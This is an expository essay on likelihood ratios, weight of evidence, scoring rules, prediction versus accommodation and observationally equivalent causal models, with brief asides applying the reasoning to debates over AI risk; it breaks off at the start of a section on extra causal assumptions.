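# Discriminating and Non-Discriminating Evidence: Why Accuracy on Past Data Need Not Separate Rival Causal Models

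## Likelihood ratios and what makes evidence discriminating

Evidence discriminates between two hypotheses when it is clearly more probable under one than under the other. If it is equally probable under both, it doesn't change their relative support, however well both predicted it. This follows from elementary probability theory, and it matters whenever people compare causal models, which describe what produces what and so cover what would happen under intervention as well as what an observer will see. Two causal models can both fit past data very well and still disagree about cases the data don't cover. This problem arises in the study of epidemics, climate and nuclear war. In the debate over catastrophic risk from AI, some writers go further and argue that no evidence now available can settle how large the risk is.

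The standard illustration is Bertrand Russell's chicken. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell observed that the man who has fed a chicken every day of its life eventually wrings its neck. Russell was asking whether repetition justifies expectation at all. The physicist David Deutsch drew a different lesson in *The Fabric of Reality*, arguing that the chicken could expect more food only because it already had some explanation of the farmer's behavior in mind. The farmer might be kind to chickens, or he might be fattening them for slaughter. Both explanations fit every feeding, but they predict different fates for the chicken.

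### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the farmer is benevolent, H₂ the hypothesis that he is fattening the chicken, and E something an onlooker sees. P(H₁) is the onlooker's probability for H₁ before seeing E, and P(H₁ | E) the probability afterwards. P(E | H₁) is the probability of E if H₁ is true. Then

(P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E)) = (P(H₁) / P(H₂)) × (P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂))

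The left side is the posterior odds, and the right side is the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The equation follows from Bayes' theorem for a single hypothesis, P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁) P(H₁) / P(E). Dividing this by the same expression for H₂ cancels P(E), the overall probability of the observation.

Now suppose the farmer feeds the chicken 20 mornings in a row. Under both hypotheses the farmer occasionally oversleeps, so the probability of feeding is 0.95 each morning, regardless of what happened on earlier mornings. The record has probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, under both. The likelihood ratio is 1, so an onlooker who started at even odds stays at even odds.

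The 21st morning is the eve of a feast. The probability of a feeding is 0.8 under H₁, since the farmer is busy and may miss it, and 0.2 under H₂, since the farmer will probably kill the chicken for the feast. The farmer feeds it. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so even odds become 4 to 1 in favour of benevolence. If no food had come, the ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4, and the odds would have become 4 to 1 against benevolence.

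The ordinary mornings also did not help forecast the 21st. The night before, an onlooker at even odds should give feeding a probability of 0.5, midway between 0.8 and 0.2, and the figure would be the same after 2,000 ordinary mornings. This is in tension with the principle Russell defends in *On Induction*, the chapter where the chicken appears: the more often two things have occurred together without exception, the more probable it is that they will do so in a new case. But Russell also wrote that probability is relative to the data, so someone who has seen only white swans but knows that colour varies within many species has a reason for caution that does not come from the number of swans seen. Knowing about the feast gives the onlooker the same kind of reason.

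Deutsch adds that one day the farmer brings more food than usual. The benevolent theory then implies that the chickens have even less to worry about, and the fattening theory implies that slaughter is close, so a single observation pushes the two forecasts further apart. Whether it also shifts the odds between the theories depends on how probable each theory made the larger ration beforehand, which Deutsch does not specify. If the probability was 0.3 under fattening and 0.1 under benevolence, the likelihood ratio is 3 in favour of fattening. If it was 0.2 under both, the forecasts change but the odds stay the same. Deutsch's claim that a correct prediction tells us nothing about the explanation behind it is therefore too strong, because it is true only when the rival theory made the predicted outcome equally probable.

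### The law of likelihood

The comparative rule used here is called the law of likelihood. Ian Hacking formulated it in 1965, and A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall later built accounts of statistical evidence around it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* states it, evidence supports one of two incompatible hypotheses over the other if and only if the evidence is more probable under that hypothesis, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support. The rule does not use prior odds, so people with very different prior odds can agree on how strongly a piece of evidence supports one hypothesis over the other.

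Whether evidence discriminates depends on which two hypotheses are being compared. Suppose a third hypothesis, H₃, is that the farmer is careless and feeds the chicken on a random half of mornings. Twenty feedings in a row have a probability of about one in a million under H₃, and the likelihood ratio of either earlier hypothesis to H₃ is (0.95 / 0.5)²⁰, roughly 376,000. The record that does not discriminate between benevolence and fattening therefore almost refutes carelessness. Evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, and it need not undermine all of them. An onlooker who initially gave each of the three hypotheses a probability of one third will end up giving almost exactly one half to benevolence and one half to fattening. A believer in either of these two hypotheses can then truthfully say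 that the evidence has raised its probability by half. A claim that evidence "supports" a model therefore can't be assessed until the rival model is specified.

One criticism of the law of likelihood is that a ratio of a given size may have no particular meaning, a doubt that Hacking himself raised in 1972 and Vieland (2016) takes up. Bayesians can reply that a ratio of 4 always multiplies the odds by 4, but this is of little use to those who adopted the law to do without prior odds. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) objects that advocates such as Royall already restrict the account by generally confining the law to simple statistical hypotheses, which fix a definite probability for every outcome.

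An older worry is that hypotheses can be tailored to the data. Suppose a coin is tossed 20 times. The hypothesis that someone rigged it to produce exactly the observed sequence gives that sequence probability 1, while a fair coin gives it about one in a million. Whatever the sequence was, the law of likelihood therefore favours rigging by about a million to one. The worry is much smaller for a hypothesis that a person could have stated before the tosses. An example is that someone rigged the coin to produce one particular sequence, with no indication of which. Spread evenly over the 1,048,576 possible sequences, this hypothesis gives the observed one the same probability as a fair coin does, so the ratio is 1.

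Bayesians average in this way over the versions of any hypothesis that leaves details unspecified. They call the resulting ratio a Bayes factor, and it reduces to a likelihood ratio when both hypotheses are simple, as *J. B. S. Haldane’s Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) explains. The ratio depends on how much weight each version gets. Suppose a broad hypothesis has two versions, one giving an observation probability 0.9 and the other 0.3, and a simple rival gives it 0.6. Someone who weights the two versions equally gets 0.6 for the broad hypothesis and a ratio of 1, so the observation does not discriminate. Someone who puts nine tenths of the weight on the first version gets 0.84 and a ratio of 1.4. These two people agree on the probability that each version gives the observation, but disagree about whether the observation discriminates between the hypotheses. "AI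 development will probably end in catastrophe" is also a broad hypothesis with many versions, so a ratio of 1 between a specific high-risk version and a specific low-risk version does not by itself settle the ratio between high risk and low risk in general.

### Weight of evidence

Likelihood ratios multiply, but it is often easier to add their logarithms. In *Weight of Evidence*, I. J. Good defined the weight of a piece of evidence as the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds, so that "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". The idea came from wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing worked out the theory for himself. Turing used base-10 logarithms and measured weight in bans and decibans, or tenths of a ban. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A ratio of 2 to 1 adds one bit, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, and a ratio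 of 1 adds nothing. The feeding on the eve of the feast carries 2 bits in favour of benevolence over fattening. The 20 ordinary feedings carry 0 bits between those two hypotheses, but about 18.5 bits against carelessness.

I. J. Good thought that a deciban, a likelihood ratio of about 5/4, was close to the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive. This gives a rough meaning to "a ratio close to 1" for a single observation, but not for a long series, because small weights add up.

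The weight of a test's evidence depends on the outcome, so judging a test in advance requires the average weight it will yield. Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded so that a six comes up a third of the time. Each six has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of loading, and every other throw has a ratio of 4/5. Averaging these ratios is useless here, because Turing proved that the average factor in favour of a false hypothesis is always 1. If the die is fair, for example, the average factor in favour of loading is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. Averaging the logarithms is more informative, giving about 0.10 bits per throw in favour of fairness if the die is fair and about 0.12 bits in favour of loading if it is loaded. It therefore takes eight to ten throws, on average, to gain one bit.

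This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true hypothesis P gives the possible outcomes probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and its rival Q gives them q₁, q₂ and so on, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback–Leibler information* extends it to continuous quantities by putting an integral in place of the sum. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951 for the statistical problem of discrimination, and one of its names, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, is "information for discrimination".

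The divergence is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two hypotheses predict alike. The proof needs only the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality at x = 1 and nowhere else. Set x = qᵢ / pᵢ, multiply through by pᵢ, and add up over every outcome that P allows:

Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ) ≤ Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ ≤ 0

The last step holds because the p's sum to 1 and the q's to at most 1. The left side is the divergence with its sign reversed and in different units, so the divergence cannot be negative. It equals zero only if qᵢ = pᵢ for every outcome with a positive probability under P. Good credits Turing with pointing this out to him in 1941. An investigator can therefore expect any test with a positive divergence to move their beliefs towards the truth, while no result of a test with zero divergence will change them.

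A test can yield much less than its expected weight of evidence. Good describes a test whose weight of evidence follows a normal distribution with an expected value of 16 decibans, a factor of 40. It still has a one in six chance of yielding less than 4 decibans, a factor of 2½.

Zero divergence is also a stronger condition than a likelihood ratio of 1 for the observed result. Suppose a test has three possible results. Both models give the first a probability of 0.95, but one model gives the second and third probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, while the other gives them 0.01 and 0.04. The test will produce a ratio of 1 in 95% of cases. In the rest, the result will favor one model by a factor of 4, so the expected weight of evidence is 0.06 bits. A long run of non-discriminating results is therefore weak grounds for concluding that the test can never discriminate. That conclusion requires knowing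 that the models also give equal probabilities to the results that did not occur, as models with different causal structures sometimes do.

### Reliability, quantity and surprise

Reliability is one quality of evidence that is easily mistaken for discrimination. An error-free record of the 20 ordinary feedings still has a ratio of 1. A neighbour who gets such things right 70% of the time might report a feeding on the eve of the feast. That report has probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 if the farmer is benevolent and 0.38 if he is fattening the chicken, a ratio of about 1.6. The ratio would be 4 if the neighbour made no errors, but even at 1.6 the report separates the two hypotheses better than the error-free record does.

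The quantity of evidence is harder to keep apart from its power to discriminate, partly because "weight" has meant both. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes used the word for something that grows with every relevant piece of evidence, whichever way the evidence points. In a published comment on Good's paper, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld recalled Keynes's picture of weight as the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and of probability as reflecting the difference between them. A large body of data can thus have great weight in Keynes's sense and none in Good's. When two models differ slightly, more data does help, but slowly. If the true probability of an outcome is 0.95 and the rival model puts it at 0.93, each observation yields about 0.005 bits on average, so one bit takes about 200 observations. The single feeding on the eve of the feast had an expected yield of 1.2 bits, equal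 to about 245 such observations.

Surprise, the most tempting substitute for the likelihood ratio, does not show which model a result favours, because the overall probability of the observation, P(E), cancels out of the odds form. A result to which both models gave one chance in a thousand may be a good reason to look for a third model, but it does not change the odds between the two. Good gives an example in which a surprising result seems to count against a hypothesis but supports it over every alternative. A casino urn contains 100 balls, each black or white, and the hypothesis is that there are 50 of each. A player draws 90,000 times, putting the ball back after each draw, and gets black 45,300 times. If the hypothesis is true, a result at least this far from half has a probability of about 0.046, which by the usual 5% convention counts as significant evidence against it. Yet the result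 is about 400 times less probable if the urn has 51 black balls than if it has 50, and every other mixture makes it less probable still.

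## When an accurate record favours one model over another

An accurate record favours a model over its rival only as far as the two made different forecasts, and logarithmic scoring measures exactly how far. A model's logarithmic score on an event is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Its total score is the sum over all the events. If models A and B gave the outcome of event i probabilities aᵢ and bᵢ, the difference between their totals is

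Σ log aᵢ − Σ log bᵢ = Σ log (aᵢ / bᵢ) = log (P(record | A) / P(record | B))

The difference is therefore the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which Good called the weight of evidence. This equality holds if each forecast took the earlier outcomes into account, because the probability of a series is the probability of the first outcome, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. It also holds for forecasts all made at the start if the events are independent within each model.

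When both models give an event the same probability, it adds log 1 = 0 to the difference. Suppose A and B agree on 200 questions and disagree on one more, where A gave 0.5 to an event that happened and B gave it 0.1. A's average lead over the 201 questions is only 0.012 bits per question, but the likelihood ratio is 5 to 1 in A's favour. That ratio comes entirely from the one disagreement, and it would be the same if both models had made the same bad forecasts on the other 200.

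Small differences in probability also add up over many events. Suppose A gave each of 50 independent events a probability of 0.70, B gave each 0.68, and all 50 happened. The likelihood ratio is (0.70 / 0.68)⁵⁰, or about 4.3 to 1 in favour of A. Counting correct predictions would not separate the models, since both have 50 out of 50.

The figure of 4.3 depends on the unbroken run, though. If 35 of the 50 events had happened, exactly the rate A expected, the ratio would have been only 1.05. The unbroken run also counts against both models, because a third model that gave each event a probability of 0.95 would be favoured over A by about 4 million to one.

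Other scoring rules do not have this link to the likelihood ratio. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Suppose A gave an event a probability of 0.99, B gave it 0.999999, and it did not happen. The Brier penalties are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but the likelihood ratio is 0.01 / 0.000001, or 10,000 to 1 in favour of A.

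### Why a good fit is weaker than it looks

Forecasting tournaments collect probabilities in advance, but many models have no dated forecasts, and their supporters cite how well they fit past events. That fit can be misleading when the model is flexible.

Suppose ten towns face a winter epidemic. In model A, each town independently has a 0.7 chance of an outbreak. In model F, the towns are also independent and share one probability p, but p can be anything from 0 to 1. Eight towns have outbreaks. The probability of that count under A is 45 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3², or 0.233. Under F it is highest when p is 0.8, where it reaches 0.302, so F fits better.

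But nobody knew beforehand that p would be 0.8. If all values of p were equally plausible, the probability that F gave to eight outbreaks is the average over all of them:

P(8 of 10 | F) = ∫₀¹ 45 p⁸ (1 − p)² dp = 1/11 ≈ 0.091

This average is F's marginal likelihood, and the Bayes factor is about 2.6 to 1 in favour of A, even though A fits the data less well. F can fit any count from 0 to 10, but it gives each the same probability of 1/11, so a count of eight does little to support it. Flexibility helps when the rigid model is wrong. If only three towns had had outbreaks, A would have given that result a probability of 0.009, and the Bayes factor would have been about 10 to 1 in favour of F.

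The penalty would have been smaller if F's supporters had said in advance that p was above 0.6. If all values above 0.6 were equally plausible, the probability of eight outbreaks under F would have been 0.20, nearly as high as under A.

Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, objected to crediting theories with free parameters for fitting data closely. A good fit does not show which outcomes the theory could not have fitted. In the epidemic example, F could have fitted every count. A good fit also does not show how firmly the data rule out the outcomes the theory cannot fit. If doctors missed many cases, and the true number of outbreaks could be anything from five to ten, the data barely constrain A. Finally, a good fit does not show how likely other outcomes were. If everyone already expected seven to nine outbreaks, even a rigid theory that predicted eight had little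 chance of fitting badly.

Roberts and Pashler knew of no lasting theory that had first won support through good fits alone. Rodgers and Rowe offered six examples, three of them from outside psychology, including Kepler's work. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that the psychological examples were flawed and that the other three were cases of good practice, because readers could see what the theory ruled out. The dispute is partly about what counts as a good fit "alone". *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* (Vanpaemel, 2020) builds on their argument that a fit is persuasive only if the theory might plausibly have failed the test. The prior predictive is the set of probabilities that a theory assigns to possible data before anyone fits its parameters. For F, this probability is 1/11 for each count.

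### Whether it matters that the prediction came first

Philosophers distinguish between predicting a result and accommodating it, which means building or adjusting a theory to fit a result that is already known. They have long disagreed about whether prediction counts for more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory cannot correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar".

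The probability P(E | H) depends on the content of H, which is the same whether someone proposed H before or after E. John Maynard Keynes therefore called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some independent reason for it, and that this reason strengthens the hypothesis.

Colin Howson made a similar point about free parameters. Suppose theories K and L start out equally probable. K implies the result. L has a free parameter with ten equally probable settings, one of which implies the result and nine of which exclude it. Once the result is in, L's supporters adopt the setting that works. This version of L fits as well as K does, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, but this version started with a tenth of L's probability. K therefore ends up ten times as probable as this version of L. Comparing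 K with L as a whole gives the same ratio, because K's marginal likelihood is 1 and L's is 0.1. Replacing a failed part of a model after the result is known uses the same kind of freedom, even if nobody writes it down as a parameter.

Evidence can support a hypothesis even if someone built the hypothesis from it. In Deborah Mayo's example, an investigator averages a class's test scores and then hypothesises that the class average is that number. The hypothesis came from the data, but it could hardly have fitted them if it were false. Searching a large set of possible correlations for striking ones is very different. If 100 independent pairs of traits are unrelated, an investigator who tests them all at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five false findings and has a 99% chance of at least one.

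Patrick Maher used a thought experiment to explain why people trust predictions more. One person names the results of 100 coin tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Another person watches the 99 tosses, recites them, and guesses the last. Even if both name the same sequence, most people would trust the first person more about toss 100. Maher's explanation is that the first person probably has a reliable method, since the chance of calling 99 fair tosses by luck is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. But Marc Lange noted that the difference in trust nearly disappears if the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, because everyone can then see the pattern and having predicted it adds little. This suggests that the timing of a prediction matters as a clue to something else, such as whether the person has a reliable method.

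Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is defective only when the method used does not guard against overfitting. Data contain random error, and a theory that follows the error too closely will fit past data better than it predicts new data.

One safeguard is the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how accurately a model will predict new data. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a model's score is

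ln P(data | best-fitting version) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. In the epidemic example, F scores ln 0.302 − 1 = −2.20 and A scores ln 0.233 = −1.45. A wins again, despite its worse fit. This penalty has a different rationale from the marginal likelihood, since it aims at predictive accuracy and does not require a prior over p.

In Hitchcock and Sober's example, Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and accurately forecasts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before she builds hers. If both arrive at the same theory, or an observer can compute and compare both Akaike scores, it makes no difference which of them made predictions. If the observer cannot see the theories or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often each kind of case occurs. But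 an observer can't easily inspect an informal model that exists mainly in someone's head, so dated forecasts are especially useful for judging such models.

### Double counting

Likelihood ratios multiply, but two observations that depend on each other within a hypothesis require care. The general rule is

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁, H)

and the factor for the second observation must take the first into account. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an essay on disputes about AI risk, illustrates this with a repeated medical test. Suppose a positive result has probability 0.9 if the patient is sick and 0.1 if the patient is healthy, so the ratio is 9. Two positives appear to give 81. But a healthy patient may test positive for a lasting reason, such as an antibody that confuses the test. If a second positive then has probability 0.9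 for that patient and 0.98 for a sick patient who has already tested positive, the second ratio is only 1.09 and the total is 9.8. For a disease that one person in 100 has, the correct probability of sickness after two positives is 9%. The careless calculation gives 45%.

The essay responds to the view that recent progress in AI should have moved people away from Eliezer Yudkowsky's models of the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. It grants that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, might have contradicted someone's theory, as might the success of training such models on human feedback. But once that training works, most theories should also predict success for related techniques, such as training a small set of added weights or altering a model's internal signals as it runs. A new paper on controlling language models is therefore further evidence against a theory only if the theory implied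 that the new technique would fail where the old one had worked. For the same reason, pessimists should not count ten reports of one kind of misbehaviour as ten separate confirmations.

In an extreme case, both models would imply that a single cause makes either all 50 events in the earlier example happen or none of them. The ratio would then be 0.70 / 0.68, or 1.03, and the figure of 4.3 would be the result of mistakenly counting one event 50 times.

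Dependence can also make evidence stronger. Suppose two hypotheses each give each of two neighbouring towns a 0.5 chance of an outbreak. Under the first, either both towns have an outbreak or neither does, and under the second, the outbreaks are independent. Learning that one town had an outbreak, without knowing about the other, does not discriminate between the hypotheses. But outbreaks in both towns have probability 0.5 under the first and 0.25 under the second, a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the ratios for each town separately would give 1.

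### Looking up only one hypothesis

People often do not ask how probable the evidence is under the rival model. In 1979, Michael Doherty and three colleagues introduced the term pseudodiagnosticity for choosing data that cannot separate two hypotheses and then drawing a conclusion from that data. They gave people two observations and two hypotheses, and let them look up two of the four likelihoods. The overwhelming majority chose pairs that do not form a likelihood ratio, which requires the likelihoods of one observation under both hypotheses.

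Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, repeated the experiment with 167 psychology students. Each student imagined finding a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle, which came from one of two islands. Stickers covered the percentage of pots on each island with each feature, and the student could peel off two. These were the figures in the first problem:

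| Feature | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| Wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| Curved handle | 52% | 58% |

Both features are more common on Shell than on Coral, and if they are independent, together they favour Shell by about 1.2 to 1. A student who looked up only the two Coral figures would see that most Coral pots have each feature, and might conclude that the pot came from Coral.

In the control group, the share of students who chose one feature on both islands rose from 20% in the first problem to 33% in the fourth. A second group had to peel a third sticker after learning the right answer, and that sticker always completed a likelihood ratio. In this group, the share rose from 26% to 71%. Being right by luck reinforced the poor strategy. All 41 control students who chose a mismatched pair in the third problem but still named the correct island chose a mismatched pair again in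 the fourth.

Training does not seem to remove the tendency. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes an experiment in which only 11 of 65 advanced medical students made the supposedly correct choice in both of two diagnostic problems. The researchers also tested whether people assume that a symptom's probabilities under the two hypotheses must add up to 100%, which would make the rival's figure redundant. The effect persisted among students who had been told that the probabilities need not add up to 100%, though it was weaker than in most earlier studies. People do much better when an experiment displays the probabilities under both hypotheses and asks which feature to check, so the difficulty seems to lie in looking for the missing figure.

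Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, argue that the usual choice was often the best one. In the version of the task they analyse, the experimenter reveals one likelihood and the participant may look up one more. Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally probable, and the first gives a symptom a probability of 0.65. If the participant knows nothing about the symptom's probability under the second hypothesis, every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible and the average is 0.5. The first hypothesis therefore already has a probability of 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.5), or 0.57.

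The best thing to look up next is whatever is most likely to correct a wrong choice. According to Crupi and colleagues, looking up the same hypothesis's probability for the other symptom raises the chance of choosing correctly by 0.084 on average, while looking up the rival's probability for the first symptom raises it by 0.053. In an experiment with these numbers, 59% of participants chose the better lookup. When the revealed figure was 0.35, the ranking reversed, and so did the majority's choice. These results fit both a biased searcher and an ideal one, so Crupi and colleagues call the evidence "nondiagnostic". They add that it does not show that people are good at choosing what to look up either.

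Their defence depends on the participant knowing nothing about the rival's figures, so it does not apply to someone who can see both models' forecasts. Suppose a model gave a probability of 0.9 to each of ten independent events, and all ten happened. Against a rival whose forecasts are unknown and average 0.5, the record favours the model by about 357 to 1, but if the rival's forecasts turn out to have been 0.9 as well, the record favours neither.

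## Different causal models that predict the same observations

Two models can match on every past forecast for different reasons, and the reason determines what could separate them. Observationally equivalent models give the same probability to everything that anyone could passively observe, so more data of the same kind will never separate them, though an intervention might. Other models have made the same predictions so far but differ about something that has not happened yet, as the benevolent and fattening theories did before the feast. Anyone able to wait for it will get discriminating evidence. Others differ slightly on almost everything, but by less than the noise in the data, so separating them takes more data or better instruments.

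People say that models "fit the data equally well" in all of these situations, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or expected weight of evidence, differs between them. When the models are observationally equivalent, it is zero for all passive data, past and future. When the models have only agreed so far, and often share most of their parts, it is zero for the past record and positive for some later observation. When the models nearly match, it is positive but small.

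### A difference too small to detect

The early growth of an epidemic is an example of a near match. In an exponential model, the number of cases at time t is E = A·exp(rt), where A is the starting level and r the growth rate. In a logistic model, growth slows as cases approach a ceiling K:

N = K / (1 + (K/A)·exp(−rt))

Since A·exp(rt) is just E, this simplifies to N = E / (1 + E/K), and therefore

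N / E = 1 − N/K

The percentage by which the logistic curve falls below the exponential is exactly the percentage of the ceiling that the logistic curve has reached. With a ceiling of 100,000 cases, the logistic model predicts 1,000 cases, or 1% of the ceiling, when the exponential predicts 1,010, a gap of 1%.

Suppose each case count has a random error of about 5%. A single count taken at that point gives, on average, about 0.03 bits of evidence for distinguishing the two models. A series of counts, one per doubling up to that point, gives about 0.04 bits. That total assumes that the exponential's starting level and growth rate are fixed in advance. If they can be adjusted to fit the counts, the difference between the models is even smaller. Yet ten doubling times later, the exponential model predicts about 1,034,000 cases and the logistic about 91,000.

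The counts become informative well before the curves look different. At 10% of the ceiling, a single count with the same error gives nearly 3 bits of evidence. An early record is also evidence against some ceilings. If cases have doubled steadily up to 1,000, a ceiling of 2,000 is implausible, but a ceiling of 100,000 and no ceiling remain almost equally well supported.

### Two variables and one arrow

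Observational equivalence already occurs with two variables. Let X be how much a person exercises and Y the person's mood, each measured in standard deviations from the average, so that both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between them is 0.6. In one model exercise affects mood, and in the other mood affects exercise:

X causes Y: Y = 0.6X + noise
Y causes X: X = 0.6Y + noise

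In both models the cause and the noise are independent and follow normal (Gaussian) distributions. The noise has variance 0.64, so the effect has variance 0.6² + 0.64 = 1. Both models produce the same joint distribution, because a two-variable normal distribution depends only on the means, the variances and the correlation.

It may seem that reversing the first equation should give a slope of 1/0.6, or 1.67. That would be right without noise. With noise of variance σ², a model with slope φ reverses to one with slope

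φ·Var(X) / (φ²·Var(X) + σ²)

as *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) gives it. Here that is 0.6 / (0.36 + 0.64), which is 0.6 again.

A third model fits equally well. A hidden cause, perhaps general health, could raise both exercise and mood while neither affects the other. The models differ only when someone intervenes, for instance by assigning people an exercise regime at random:

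| Model | Expected Y when X is seen to be 2 | Expected Y when someone sets X to 2 | Expected X when someone sets Y to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| A hidden cause affects both | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

A million passive observations provide 0 bits of evidence for any of these models over another. If "X causes Y" is true, setting X to 2 for one person and measuring Y provides an average of 1.1 bits in its favour over "Y causes X". If "Y causes X" is true, the same experiment provides an average of 1.7 bits in its favour over "X causes Y". But setting X cannot distinguish the last two models in the table, however many people take part, because both imply that setting X has no effect on Y. Only an intervention on Y would distinguish them.

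### Chains, forks and colliders

With three or more variables, passive data can sometimes reveal part of the causal structure. Researchers draw a causal model as a graph in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects and never form a loop. In *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, Verma and Pearl (1990) call two graphs equivalent if they can produce the same probability distributions, a relation now known as Markov equivalence.

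Three variables in a row can form a chain (A → B → C), a fork (A ← B → C) or a collider (A → B ← C). The joint probability of a, b and c is P(a)·P(b | a)·P(c | b) in a chain and P(b)·P(a | b)·P(c | b) in a fork. These products are equal because P(a)·P(b | a) and P(b)·P(a | b) are both the probability of a and b together. Any joint distribution that fits the chain therefore also fits the fork. Both graphs imply that A and C are independent once B is known.

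The collider, in which A and C both cause B, predicts a different pattern. Suppose A is whether a car's battery is charged, C is whether there is fuel in the tank, and B is whether the car starts. A and C are independent until we know whether the car starts. But if the car fails to start and the battery turns out to be charged, an empty tank becomes more likely. No chain or fork in which both links matter produces this pattern.

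Verma and Pearl's criterion generalises the example. Two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same uncoupled colliders. An uncoupled collider is a variable that receives arrows from two variables with no link between them. The links in A – B – C can be directed in four ways. The two chains and the fork are equivalent to one another, but not to the collider. If A and C are also linked, no collider is uncoupled, so all six loop-free versions are equivalent. Ten variables that are all linked to one another have 10!, or 3,628,800, equivalent graphs.

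Verma and Pearl's formal definition of equivalence concerns only the probabilities of variables observed without intervention, although their paper's abstract describes equivalent models as ones that no experiment could distinguish. Experiments can separate a chain from a fork, as Ni (2026) shows for linear models in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*. In the chain from A to C, if each unit of A adds b to B and each unit of B adds c to C, then raising A by one unit raises C by bc. In the fork, and in the chain from C to A, raising A does not change C.

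Graphs that are not equivalent can also produce identical data if effects cancel. Suppose A raises B, B raises C, and A also lowers C directly by just enough to offset its effect through B. A and C will then be uncorrelated, as in the collider. The usual reply is that exact cancellation has probability zero if effect strengths are drawn from a smooth distribution. That assumption is less plausible for a system designed to cancel disturbances, such as a thermostat, and even a near-cancellation can mislead in a finite sample.

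### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) places such examples in a general framework that sorts questions into three layers, called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers passive observations, such as how often patients who take a drug survive. Doing covers interventions, such as how many patients would survive if doctors gave the drug to everyone. Imagining covers counterfactuals, which compare what happened to an individual with what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a particular patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

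The causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every causal model, the answers in one layer do not determine all the answers in the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for every causal model there is another that gives the same probabilities to all passive observations but different probabilities to the results of some intervention.

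The proof has two cases. If some visible variable in the first model affects another, a second model can attribute the whole pattern to one hidden variable, so that no visible variable affects any other. If no visible variable affects another, it is possible to add an effect that passive data do not show. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the second case with a treatment and two fair coins, which stand for hidden facts about each patient. In one model, the first coin decides whether the patient takes the treatment and the second whether the patient recovers, so treatment has no effect. In the other model, the coins work as follows:

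| First coin, second coin | Takes the treatment? | Recovers? | Would recover with the treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0, 0 | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0, 1 | No | No | Yes |

Each row has probability 1/4, so an observer sees no correlation between treatment and recovery, as in the first model. But the patients in the last row never take the treatment, and they are the only ones it would help. Giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. Correlation alone therefore does not establish whether a treatment has an effect.

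Bareinboim and colleagues add that causal inference can still be possible despite the theorem. Researchers can often draw conclusions about interventions from passive data if they also know part of the causal graph. The theorem means that this knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the passive data.

### What extra assumptions can reveal

One objection is that real data contain more than correlations and independences. The exercise model could be reversed because all its variables were normally distributed, and linear models with independent noise can be reversed only in that case.

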